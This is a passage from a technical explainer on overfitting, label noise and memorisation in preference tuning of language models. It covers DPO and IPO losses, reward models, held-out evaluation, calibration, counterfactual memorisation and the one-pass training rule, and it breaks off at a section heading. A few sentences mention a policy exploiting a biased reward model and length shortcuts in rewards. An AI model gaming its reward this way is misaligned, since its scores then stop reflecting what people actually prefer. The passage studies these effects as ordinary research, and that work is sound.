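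The KL penalty can't stop the policy from moving all its probability to a response that is always preferred, because Bradley-Terry gives that response an infinite reward advantage and the penalty is finite. If the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of one half, moving all the probability to one of them produces a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, so the penalty is 0.69β. The reward difference equals the log-odds of the preference, which also grow quickly well before the preference rate reaches 100%. Raising the rate from 99% to 99.3% adds about as much reward as raising it from 50% to 60%.

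This argument describes the end point of training, and real runs stop long before it. In *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025), DPO runs from the same 7-billion-parameter model ended closer to the reference policy when β was larger. A simple calculation suggests why. If each pair's h rose independently in proportion to its own gradient, late in training it would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, divided by β. A larger β therefore slows the drift but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go. IPO, the loss that Azar and colleagues propose instead, has a finite target for h.

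### Whether a separate reward model is safer

The older method of training a separate reward model first has the same flaw in theory, since a perfectly fitted reward model leads to the same optimal policy as DPO. Azar and colleagues argue that reward models are safer in practice because they are underfitted. Their scores stay finite, partly because developers regularise them, so the KL penalty can still balance them.

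The argument is sound but incomplete, because the protection comes from stopping early rather than from having a second network. Suppose a reward model stops training at a margin of 2.2 on some pair. A policy fully optimised against it with β = 0.1 will reach h = 22, and DPO reaches the same gap on that pair if it stops when βh is 2.2. A separate reward model does help in one way. Its scores stay fixed while the policy trains, so extra policy training approaches a finite target instead of moving the target further away.

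Reward models can also overfit. Zhu and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, drawing each label at random according to the model's Bradley-Terry probability. They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and test loss began to rise after one or two passes through the data. Cohere's report on its language model, *Command A* (2025), describes reward models that memorise heavily and collapse on a second pass.

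In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether noise in a reward model's labels reaches the policy despite the KL penalty. They trained one reward model on clean labels and another on labels with 30% flipped, then used reinforcement learning to tune a policy against each. A third reward model served as the gold standard. The clean model's policy kept improving, while the noisy model's policy lost gold score later in training. The noisy model's policy also moved further from the reference policy, which is the opposite of what a mild, underfitted reward should produce. On helpfulness prompts, the win rate was 74.3% for the clean model's policy and 48.7% for the noisy model's. The experiment did not test DPO with the same noise, so it can't show whether DPO or a separate reward model is safer, only that a separate reward model does not by itself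 protect the policy from label noise.

### Both responses can lose probability

The DPO loss depends on two responses only through the log-ratio gap h. A gap of 22 can arise because the preferred response's log-probability rose by 2 and the other's fell by 20, or because they fell by 30 and 52. The loss is the same either way, but in the second case the preferred response has become about ten trillion times less likely, and the probability taken from both responses has gone to text that nobody compared.

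Like many others, Asadi and colleagues observed such a fall in the two responses' combined log-probability during DPO training. They explain it by deriving the same DPO loss from a different objective, one that penalizes departures from the reference policy only on the responses in the dataset.

With that narrower penalty, probability can move to an uncompared response without being penalized. Suppose the best uncompared response has reward R. At the optimum, a compared response with reward r keeps probability only up to the point where r − β log(π/π_ref) − β falls to R. If r is no higher than R, then log(π/π_ref) is at most −1, so the response, whether preferred or rejected, keeps at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability. The condition r ≤ R is easy to meet, because a prompt usually has two compared responses and a practically unlimited number of others, at least one of which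 is probably as good.

The result describes the optimum of the alternative objective. The DPO loss does not depend on the total probability of the two responses, so it permits the fall without requiring it. Asadi and colleagues also suggest that DPO creates little pressure to move probability to responses very unlike the compared ones, which may be why a larger β still limits the overall drift in practice. But DPO does not directly restrain where the lost probability goes, whereas reinforcement learning does, because the policy generates its own responses during training, and any response that becomes more likely gets a score and counts towards the KL penalty.

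For a mislabelled pair, DPO lowers the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and it may lower both probabilities. A loss with a finite target for h removes the incentive for an infinite gap, but it can still lower both probabilities. Asadi and colleagues find that IPO and DPO with softened labels also tend to do this, because those losses also depend only on the compared responses.

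### What shared features change

So far each pair has had its own margin. In a neural network, a step on one pair changes the margins of others, and this can keep a wrong label from having much effect. The simplest case is a language model in which developers tune only the last layer. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, show that with a uniform reference policy, DPO then becomes logistic regression. The margin is

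m = β θ · [φ(preferred) − φ(other)],

where φ is the fixed vector of features that the rest of the network computes for a response, and θ holds the weights that training adjusts. A step on one pair raises the margin of another if their feature differences point in similar directions, and lowers it if they point in opposite directions.

When 100 pairs differ only in one shared feature, such as whether a response answers the question, and 20 of the labels are flipped, the clean pairs push the feature's weight up and the flipped pairs push it down. If m is the margin in the true direction, these effects balance when 80σ(−m) = 20σ(m), which gives m = 1.39. This is the ideal margin for a flip rate of 20%. The ordinary loss with hard labels reaches it because the pairs share a feature, so all 100 labels determine a single weight.

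A large model also has features specific to each pair, such as an unusual phrase. If each pair has one such feature, as strong as the shared one, the shared feature receives a net push of 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30 at first, while each specific feature receives 0.5. The shared feature initially grows 60 times as fast, so the flipped pairs get margins that contradict their labels. As the shared margin nears 1.39, the net push on the shared feature approaches zero. Each flipped pair's specific feature then receives a push of about 0.8, against 0.2 for a clean pair's, and the model begins to memorise the flipped labels.

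Once the model has memorised a flipped pair, that pair no longer pushes against the shared feature, so the shared margin starts to grow again and passes 1.39. If the specific features never recur, accuracy on new pairs doesn't change, but the predictions become overconfident and the held-out loss rises.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a version of the voting argument for training that stops after a limited number of steps. The prompts fall into two clusters with opposite preferences, and a random fraction ε of the labels is wrong. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new prompts stays near zero until ε comes close to one half. If they overlap more, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the factor that applies to repeated votes on a single pair, and it grows faster as the clusters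 become more diffuse. The guarantee covers DPO, IPO and a hinge loss called SLiC, so early in training the choice among them may matter less than the quality of the features.

Im and Li tested the prediction on Llama models with two sets of statements, one about removing safety precautions and one about acausal trades. The model's internal representations separated the agreeing and disagreeing statements about 3.6 times as widely in the second set, and accuracy on that set held up at higher flip rates. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the statements more widely in both sets and was more robust. These conditions are favourable, however, because in the theory every prompt has the same two one-token responses, so all the pairs provide evidence on the same question. Two long answers to an unusual prompt may share much less with the rest of the data.

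Reward models trained on ordinary dialogue behave in a broadly similar way. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on each version. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of the smaller model, which has 86 million parameters, by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% flipped. Its average margin shrank much sooner and had halved at a flip rate of 16%. Random flips should have this effect on a model that learns from shared features, since they reduce the ideal margin without changing which response is better.

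The larger model, with 2 billion parameters, lost half its margin only at a flip rate of about 33%. An ideal margin would have halved at a flip rate of 25% or lower, whatever the true preference rate. The larger model may therefore have become overconfident, although the 33% estimate comes from a fitted curve and is uncertain by about three percentage points.

### Whether models learn clean pairs first

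The example with 100 pairs implies that the model learns the clean labels before the flipped ones. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that this happens in a small neural network trained with the logistic loss, which reward models also use. Each input combines random noise unique to that input with a signal that depends on the true label. At the end of the first stage of training, the network assigns every example to its true class, even if its recorded label is flipped. In the second stage, the training loss approaches zero, and the network fits some of the flipped labels by using the noise unique to those inputs.

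The error on new data is then at least half the lower of the two classes' flip rates. If both classes have 20% of their labels flipped, for example, the error is at least 10%. But the proof uses test examples that reuse noise from the training examples, so memorisation does harm because the memorised features recur. It might do less harm if the noise were entirely new. The proof also requires the signal and the noise to be of comparable strength, given the number of examples.

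Networks can also fit wrong labels before correct ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), this happened when networks learned arithmetic from partly wrong answers, and the gap was wider when fewer answers were wrong. It also happened early in training on images of handwritten digits. Each training step in these experiments used the whole dataset, and the proposed explanation is that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient per example than a correct one. Preference tuning uses small batches and starts from a pretrained model that already has useful features, so language models are more likely to fit the correct labels first, though this is not guaranteed.

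Evidence from preference data mostly supports the view that models fit clean labels before noisy ones, though with a great deal of overlap. Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a reward model's training set and found that flipped labels made up 78% of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, about twice their share of the whole dataset. Some pairs also have persistently high loss when no labels have been flipped. For one HH-RLHF prompt, which asks what it means to be antisocial, the annotator preferred a response that failed to understand the question to one that answered it. The model's loss on this pair stays high because the features it learned from other pairs favour the rejected response.

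The separation is weaker in DPO. *PLC-DPO* uses the margins to estimate the probability that each label is flipped. With 20% of labels flipped at random, its estimates averaged 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the rest. Given one pair of each kind, the flipped one had the higher estimate 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) measures how far a pair's margin drops after a small shift of the model's weights in an unfavourable direction. Flipped pairs tended to develop larger drops, but the two groups again overlapped.

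Some of the overlap is unavoidable. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives the lowest possible error for judging from one label whether it was flipped, given the true margin m and even prior odds. This error is 1/(1 + e^|m|), or 10% at a margin of 2.2 and 38% at 0.5. On close pairs, a flipped label looks the same as an honest minority preference, so no training order could separate them perfectly.

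Shared features also protect only against errors that are scattered at random. If annotators favour long answers, the wrong labels share a feature, and a model will learn it as early as any other. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines a related case, in which every preferred response comes from one language model and every rejected response from another. A model trained with DPO can then learn to recognise which of the two wrote a response, and its margins and training accuracy rise without a matching improvement in its answers. This can happen even if every label is correct, because the preferred responses all have the same source. Training accuracy differed by about 27% between this data and pairs that a judge had chosen from a larger pool of models.

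## Measuring overfitting and memorisation

High training accuracy can come from learning what people prefer, from recognising which model wrote a response, or from memorising individual labels. Telling these apart requires further measurements, most of which need held-out preference pairs.

### Accuracy and loss on held-out pairs

To detect overfitting, developers track accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin) and average loss on both the training pairs and a held-out set.

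Held-out accuracy and held-out loss can give different starting points for overfitting. Suppose a model gets 70% of held-out pairs right, with a margin of m > 0 on each of those pairs and −m on each of the others. Its average loss is then log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.3m.

| Checkpoint | Held-out accuracy | Size of margins | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 0.85 | 0.611 |
| Middle | 70% | 2 | 0.727 |
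| Late | 72% | 4 | 1.138 |

A model that gives every pair a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693. The middle checkpoint still picks the preferred response 70% of the time, but its loss is higher than 0.693 because its margins have grown. By the late checkpoint, accuracy has improved slightly, while the loss has nearly doubled.

Which figure matters more depends on how developers will use the scores. In best-of-n sampling, multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change which response is selected. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so inflated margins let the policy drift further from the reference policy.

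To distinguish inflated margins from worse judgement, one can divide all the margins by a single constant, chosen to minimise the loss on half of the held-out pairs, and recompute the loss on the other half. For the middle checkpoint, the constant is about 2.35 and the loss returns to 0.611. If the loss stays above its earlier minimum after rescaling, the model has also become worse at ordering the responses or at telling clear preferences from close ones.

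Wills and colleagues show that a predictor's accuracy falls short of the best attainable by at most √(2 × excess loss), where excess loss is the predictor's loss minus the lowest loss any predictor could reach. An excess of 0.005 therefore guarantees accuracy within ten percentage points of the best. Good accuracy, however, puts no limit on the loss, as the table shows.

The best attainable accuracy is usually well below 100%. If people prefer one response 80% of the time on every pair, no model can predict more than 80% of their choices. Flipped labels in the held-out set lower the measured accuracy further. With a flip rate of 20%, a true accuracy of 90% is measured as 74%, and a five-point lead over another model shrinks to three. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs is about 1.4 points, so a three-point lead is easy to miss. Carefully relabelling the held-out pairs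 recovers the full difference.

For DPO, it also helps to record how often the tuned model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, and the log-probability of each response, because neither can be worked out from the margin.

The training loss curve can show memorisation. During the first pass through the data, the model has not yet seen each pair when it reaches it, so the training loss is in effect a held-out loss. On the second pass the model has seen every pair before, and any sudden drop in training loss between the passes comes from that exposure. Verhoeven and colleagues saw a sharp drop at the start of each new pass, including in the five runs they extended to ten passes. Between the first and third passes, held-out accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community, the two public datasets they used.

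### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. A calibration test groups held-out pairs by the probability the model gives to the higher-scoring response, then compares each group's average probability with the share of labels that agree with the model. If a group of 400 pairs has an average probability of 0.95 and 74% agreement, the model is overconfident on that group by 21 points, far more than the standard error of about two points.

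If 20% of labels are flipped at random, recorded preference rates can't exceed 80%, so held-out predictions of 0.99 clearly indicate overconfidence. A model calibrated to the recorded labels will understate the true preferences, and correcting for that requires an estimate of the flip rate.

A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. If it predicts 0.7 for every pair and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish an obvious choice from a close one. Errors can also cancel, for example if a model is overconfident when the longer response wins and underconfident when the shorter one does, so the check should cover such groups separately. Some losses don't treat the margin as a log-odds, so their margins need rescaling before the comparison is meaningful.

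### Choosing the held-out pairs

Splitting a dataset at random by pair can leak answers from the training set into the held-out set. In Community, users picked the best of four responses, so each prompt yields three pairs that share the same preferred response. If a random 20% of pairs are held out, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the training set contains at least one of the other two pairs from a held-out pair's prompt. A model could then get the held-out pair right by remembering the preferred response. Keeping all pairs from a prompt in the same set prevents this.

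A stricter split, used by Verhoeven and colleagues, holds out whole annotators to test whether the model has learned preferences that other people share. Another holds out every response from certain source models to test whether the reward model judges the responses themselves or recognises which model wrote them. Suppose accuracy is 72% on a random split, 70% on new prompts and 62% on new source models, with training sets of equal size. Recognising the sources would most likely explain most of the ten-point fall. None of these splits can detect a bias that all the annotators share, because the held-out labels contain it too.

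The prompts in public benchmarks may also already be in the training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) notes that RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, took many of its pairs from the older benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used new human prompts instead, and models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The drop doesn't measure the amount of contamination, because the new benchmark is also deliberately harder.

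Developers can search their training data for benchmark prompts and remove the matches, or write test prompts after finalising the training set. They often can't check the data used to train the underlying language model before preference tuning. A held-out set also loses its value if developers use it repeatedly to choose checkpoints, β and the loss, because their choices gradually adapt to it. They can avoid this by keeping a separate test set and using it only once, for the final evaluation.

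The choice of test set can change how harmful noise appears to be. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models after flipping 40% of the training labels. For HH-RLHF, the flips lowered accuracy on the dataset's own test pairs from 68% to 60%, but lowered accuracy on RewardBench by only two points. For Skywork-Reward, a carefully filtered dataset, they lowered RewardBench accuracy from 84% to 61%. The model trained on unflipped HH-RLHF labels scored only 67% on RewardBench, so its accuracy there had much less room to fall.

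### Planted flips and gold labels

With ordinary data nobody knows which labels are wrong, so experimenters flip a random share of the training labels and record which ones they flipped. After training, they measure how often the model agrees with the training labels, separately for flipped and clean pairs. Overall training accuracy can't replace this measurement because it combines the two groups. If 20% of labels are flipped, a model that matches every clean label and no flipped label has a training accuracy of 80%, and so does a model that matches 80% of each group.

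A model can match a flipped label through ordinary error as well as memorisation, so its results on held-out pairs are needed as a baseline. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of the original labels on held-out pairs. It would then match 30% of flipped labels without ever having seen them.

| Recorded labels | Matched in training | Matched when held out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88% | 70% | 18 points |
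| Flipped | 55% | 30% | 25 points |

Here, including pairs in the training set raised accuracy on the flipped labels more than on the clean ones. Accuracy on the flipped pairs, measured against their original labels, fell from 70% to 45%. This drop is the direct damage from fitting the planted errors. Held-out accuracy shows whether the damage spread to other pairs.

The original labels contain errors, so the clean group does too. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, a tenth of the planted flips will correct a mistake. Random flips are also easier to resist than errors with a pattern, so a thorough test would add a second set of flips concentrated on, say, pairs with a short preferred response.

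A gold reward model removes the first problem, because every label comes from its scores. Researchers can always label the higher-scoring response as preferred, or draw each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. With the second method, the true preference rate is known for every pair, so the excess loss can be calculated exactly. For a pair with a true rate of 0.8, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.500. Predicting 0.95 gives 0.640 and predicting 0.65 gives 0.555. Both predictions are off by 15 points, but the overconfident one has about two and a half times as much excess loss.

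A gold model can also score responses that the policy writes later, which a fixed set of human labels can't do. But it is less realistic than human labels because its preferences never form cycles, its simulated annotators all have the same taste, and its own faults count as correct. If the gold model overrates long answers, a learned model that does the same will score well on every check against the gold model.

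### Win rates of the tuned model

Developers ultimately care about the quality of the tuned model's answers. To measure a win rate, they have the model answer new prompts and ask people or a strong language model to compare each answer with one from a baseline. With 300 prompts and no ties, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is almost three percentage points, so detecting small differences between training methods takes many more prompts.

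Different benchmarks, and even different measures from one benchmark, can give conflicting results. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the full UltraFeedback dataset with training it on a selected third. They used SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. Using the selected third raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 17.5% to 25.2%. On MT-Bench it raised the win rate from 47.5% to 50.9% but lowered the average score from 5.42 to 5.13. MT-Bench has only 80 two-part questions, and the 3.4-point difference in win rate is within its sampling error.

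Win rate can change for several reasons. It may fall because the model fitted bad labels, because the policy exploited an accurate but biased reward model, or because tuning went too far in general. It may rise because the answers got longer and the judge favours length. Held-out accuracy isn't a safe substitute. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the best reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after reinforcement learning. Measuring win rate and held-out accuracy on the same checkpoints, and recording answer length, narrows down the cause.

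### Counterfactual memorisation

Held-out pairs show how a model handles new data on average, but they can't show which training pairs it memorised. Counterfactual memorisation measures this for each pair by comparing models trained on the pair with models trained without it. The score is the average probability that the first group assigns to the recorded preference, minus the average for the second group.

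Removing examples one at a time is impractical. Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculate in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that scoring n examples this way with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of n/σ² training runs. For 50,000 examples and a σ of 0.1, that is about five million runs. They instead train each model on a random 70% of the data, so every run provides evidence about every example, whether it was included or held out. The number of runs then depends only on the precision required. They used 2,000 runs for the image dataset ImageNet and 4,000 for smaller datasets.

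A low score can mean either that the model predicts the label well without training on the pair, or that it predicts the label poorly even after training on it. For example, a score of 0.05 can come from probabilities of 0.95 with the pair and 0.90 without it, or from 0.20 and 0.15. In the second case the model still favours the opposite label after training on the pair, which makes the pair a good candidate for relabelling. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 language models on random quarters of each of three text collections. They found low scores for the hardest documents because the models predicted them poorly even after training on them. Documents with many near-copies also scored low, because removing one copy left the others. Preference datasets have the same problem wherever several pairs share a prompt, which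 is another reason to hold those pairs out together.

High scores are ambiguous too. Feldman and Zhang inspected high-scoring ImageNet images and found a mixture of unusual images and mislabelled ones. About 32% of ImageNet images scored 0.3 or more, and removing them all lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size, so the memorised images were more useful than average. A developer who discarded every high-scoring pair would therefore lose good data along with the errors.

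To reduce computation, Feldman and Zhang tried training the network once and retraining only its last layer on each subset. This failed completely to detect memorised examples, which suggests that the memorisation happens in the deeper layers. Retraining only the output layer of a reward model would probably miss memorised examples too.

### What reward models memorised in PRISM and Community

Verhoeven and colleagues brought this method to reward models in July 2026, using two preference datasets, PRISM and Community. PRISM has 57,900 preference pairs from about 1,400 users, who rated responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The part of Community they used has 137,000 pairs from 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States, and all its responses come from one Llama model. The reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, which has a billion parameters. They were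 trained with LoRA, which updates only small added matrices, here about 2% of the model's size, and tends to reduce memorisation.

The researchers then looked for features associated with the scores. They recorded 84 properties of each response, such as length, politeness and compliance with the request, and added the datasets' information about users and source models. They trained a small network to predict a pair's scores from the differences between its two responses. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution to those predictions.

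| Feature group | Dataset | Right when in training | Right when held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of users' preference | PRISM | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Strength of users' preference | Community | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Source model | PRISM | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| User characteristics | Community | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | PRISM | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
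| Length and complexity | Community | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

In both datasets, the reward models memorised pairs more when users had a strong preference. In PRISM, performance on training pairs rose steadily with the gap between the two ratings, while performance on held-out pairs barely changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. They argue that an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious choices and memorise the subtle ones.

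This reading is open to question. The pairs were easy for the users who rated them, but the flat held-out curve suggests that most weren't much easier for the model. If labels on close pairs are the least reliable, a model that memorises those pairs learns many labels that could have gone the other way. A strongly stated preference is more likely to be a correct label, so memorising it may be less harmful, even if it doesn't help much.

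The best predictor of memorisation in PRISM was which language model wrote the response. The reward models strongly favoured responses from certain language models, and ranked the models in nearly the same order as the users did. When a user preferred an answer from an unpopular model, the reward models did badly on that pair if it was held out and much better if they had trained on it. They had learned the general ranking and memorised the exceptions. Performance also fell when both responses came from the same model, which removed this cue.

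Community has no such cue, but its reward models memorised pairs from users with at most a secondary education far more than pairs from other users. The two groups did not differ in English proficiency or choice of topics, but about nine in ten of the less educated users joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models picked up on the recruitment wave through the users' prompts and choices. Education and recruitment wave overlap so heavily in these data that their effects are hard to separate.

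On held-out pairs, the reward models tended to favour the longer or more complex response, so they did well when users had preferred it too. They had to memorise pairs in which users preferred the shorter response, and the most heavily memorised part of PRISM includes pairs whose preferred response is a single word. Refusals followed a similar pattern, because the models predicted that users would prefer an answer that complied.

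Counterfactual memorisation counts a shortcut such as preferring longer answers as generalisation, because the shortcut also applies to held-out pairs. It counts only the exceptions as memorised. The same is true of recognising which model wrote an answer. Testing the reward model on answers from source models it has never seen would show how much of its apparent generalisation depends on that recognition.

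### How far the findings hold

The result on strong preferences is partly built into the training for PRISM. Verhoeven and colleagues put the gap between the two ratings into the loss, grouped into four levels worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The recipe they followed, from Meta's Llama 2 model, subtracts this value from the margin, which makes the push on the margin σ(gap − m). At a margin of 2.2, a pair at the top level gets a push of 0.23, compared with 0.10 for a pair at the bottom. The loss therefore demands a closer fit to strong preferences, whatever the model would have done otherwise. (Their printed formula has a plus sign, which would weaken the push to 0.04, but it also repeats the preferred response's score where the other response's belongs, so the sign may be a misprint.)

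Community's reward models were trained without this term, and strength of preference still predicted memorisation best. That is better evidence, but Community's users marked only their favourite response, so the researchers inferred the strength of each preference from the choices of other users who saw the same prompt. Users were given a pre-written prompt only about 2% of the time.

The scores for individual pairs are also rough, because each held-out average rests on only five runs. If the predicted probability for a pair has a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, the standard error of its score is √(0.04/5 + 0.04/20) = 0.10, and the five held-out runs account for four-fifths of the variance. For Feldman and Zhang's 2,000 ImageNet runs, their error formula gives an upper limit of about 0.05 on the typical error. Averages over thousands of pairs are much steadier than single scores, but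 the errors won't fully cancel because the same 25 models produced all the scores. Ten runs per pair with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated scores on PRISM and slightly more memorisation, but reward models in current use are often larger still.

The table reports only associations, so it can't show whether changing a feature would change what the reward model memorises. The predictive network explains 39% of the variation in memorisation for PRISM and about a third for Community. Those percentages may be too high, because the researchers tested the network on a random fifth of the pairs, and its training data usually included other pairs from the same users. An experiment could settle some of these causal questions, for example by rewriting responses from several models in a uniform style and measuring memorisation again.

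The scores come from models that the researchers trained for three passes to observe memorisation clearly, although held-out accuracy was best after one. Before preference training, the models had also spent one pass learning to write the preferred responses, so some of their advantage on training pairs may come from familiarity with those texts.

Most importantly for the choice of loss, the study didn't test any loss with soft targets. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that Bradley-Terry training encourages the model to widen margins where this is easy, and they call for research on this. Repeating the 25 runs with another loss would test it directly but would need a different score. Suppose a model trained on hard labels gives the recorded preferences an average probability of 0.99 in training and 0.50 when they are held out. Suppose another, trained with targets of 0.9, gives them 0.90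 and 0.50. Their memorisation scores are 0.49 and 0.40, even if both models match every training label, because the softer target limits confidence. Counting right and wrong answers instead of averaging probabilities would avoid this.

### Cheaper maps of a preference dataset

Most developers can't do twenty-five training runs for each dataset and loss. Five-fold cross-validation gives a coarser estimate of memorisation with only five runs. Each preference pair is held out of one run and included in the other four. The resulting estimates are too noisy to judge single pairs but good enough to compare large groups, such as pairs with deliberately flipped labels and pairs with clean labels.

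*Dataset Cartography* (2020) plots each example by the mean and spread of measurements taken during a single training run. It found that examples the model struggled to learn were often labelling errors. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues used a similar method on preference pairs, based on the mean and variance of each pair's loss across training passes. They then trained reward models on different halves of HH-RLHF. On helpfulness prompts, a policy tuned with the reward model from the low-loss half won 41% of comparisons with reference answers and lost 22%. The figures were 32% and 25% with the full dataset, and 25% and 47% with the half whose losses fluctuated most.

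These maps are good at finding suspect pairs but poor at measuring memorisation. Once a model has memorised a wrong label, the pair's loss is as low as that of a correctly labelled pair, and averaging over many passes dilutes the high loss it had at first. A pair whose loss fluctuates might have a memorised wrong label, or its two responses might just be similarly good. Only the comparison with a model that never saw the pair can separate a label the model memorised from one it could have predicted without training on that pair.

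Lee and colleagues map a dataset without training a model. They score the responses with a judge or an existing reward model, then plot each prompt's average quality against the variation. To flag doubtful labels, they calculate the cosine similarity between the labels and the scores. This can be a weak signal for a single pair. If two responses score 8 and 6, and the better one is labelled 1 and the other 0, the similarity is 0.8, and reversing the labels only lowers it to 0.6. The method also assumes the judge's scores are correct, so a label that conflicts with the judge's bias will look like a mistake.

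### Memorisation in the tuned language model

Most studies of the final language model come from privacy research, where the concern is that someone could recover the training data. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given example was in the training set. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) designed one for preference pairs in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*. They divide each response's probability under the tuned model by its probability under a reference model, then subtract the other response's ratio from the preferred one's. They report how often a random training pair scores higher than a random unseen pair, so 0.5 is chance.

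On questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the figure was 0.93 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO and 0.52 for the same model tuned by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning policy trained only on scores from a reward model, not on the pairs, so its figure doesn't show whether the reward model had memorised them. The data mattered as much as the method. When the task was to write positive film reviews, the DPO figure for the same Mistral model was only 0.56. That model could tell preferred from rejected reviews more than 90% of the time after a fifth of a pass through the training data, so it had little need to memorise any particular pair.

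This measurement is attractive because it takes one training run and depends only on the order of the values, so rescaling them by a positive constant does not change it. It can still mislead in a comparison of losses. A loss with a finite target draws the log-ratio gaps of training pairs towards one value, and some unseen pairs may overshoot it. The attack would then look weaker even if the training pairs could be identified by how their gaps cluster. Plotting the gaps for training and unseen pairs would reveal this.

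In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) gave a model the beginning of a training example and counted the example as memorised if the model reproduced the rest almost exactly but a control model that hadn't seen the example did not. A small Gemini model fine-tuned directly on about 3,500 Python programs memorised 17.6% of them. When the programs were used to train a reward model instead, and the Gemini model was then tuned against it by reinforcement learning using only the prompts from those programs, it memorised 0.9%.

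The same test on IPO, the loss with a finite target for h, gave 18.2% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 19.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The IPO models memorised only 0.6% of a second set, which tested whether they would reproduce invented file paths containing people's names. The IPO runs used different base models from the reinforcement learning runs, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. There were no matching DPO runs, so the comparison can't show whether IPO leads to more or less copying than DPO. But a finite target doesn't prevent copying, because it limits only the change in the ratio between two responses' probabilities. A model can meet the target while making the preferred response likely enough to reproduce word for word.

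## Choosing how long to train

Developers can limit overfitting without changing the loss by training for less time. Early stopping requires nothing extra and works with any loss, so a new loss is only worth adopting if it does better than the ordinary loss with training stopped at a good point.

The earlier example of a single pair, with a true preference rate of 0.8 and one label, suggests that it may be hard to beat a well-timed stop with a soft target. The best stopping point there was a margin of 0.75. A soft target of 0.68 settles at the same margin however long training lasts, so the best soft target only matches the best stop on this pair. With a target of 0.9, the margin eventually grows to 2.2, where the expected loss on a second label is higher than before training. A soft target could do better than early stopping on a whole dataset, because different pairs need different stopping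 points but the run can stop only once.

### The one-pass rule

The practice of training a reward model for only one epoch, or pass over the data, comes largely from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that changing the reward model's learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for more than one epoch quickly made the validation loss worse.

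Meta also trained the reward models in *Llama 2* (2023) for a single pass over the data, because training longer had sometimes caused overfitting in earlier experiments. It had 2.9 million comparisons, about half of which it had collected itself, and accuracy was still rising as it added more. Developers who can keep collecting new comparisons have little reason to reuse old ones.

### How one pass can overfit

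InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Each pair appeared only once in that pass, but each response appeared up to eight times at different points in training. When a response appeared again, earlier updates had already changed its score.

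These labels are also far from independent. If a labeller mistakenly ranks the worst of nine responses first, all eight pairs containing that response get the wrong label. When the pairs are shuffled, that one mistake causes eight separate updates in the wrong direction.

OpenAI solved the problem by putting all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses. For a prompt with nine responses, the network scores each response once and learns from all 36 comparisons in one update. Validation accuracy and loss both improved considerably. Training also took less compute, since scoring the 36 pairs separately would take 72 evaluations instead of nine. Lambert adds that averaging stops prompts with many responses from dominating training, because nine responses produce six times as many pairs as four.

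Some of the improvement may have come from making fewer updates. With 64 prompts per batch, the 33,207 training prompts gave about 519 updates per pass. Shuffled pairs in batches of 64 would have given up to 36 times as many. The problem also arises without long rankings. The three pairs from each Community prompt share a preferred response, so they belong in the same batch too.

### What developers do now

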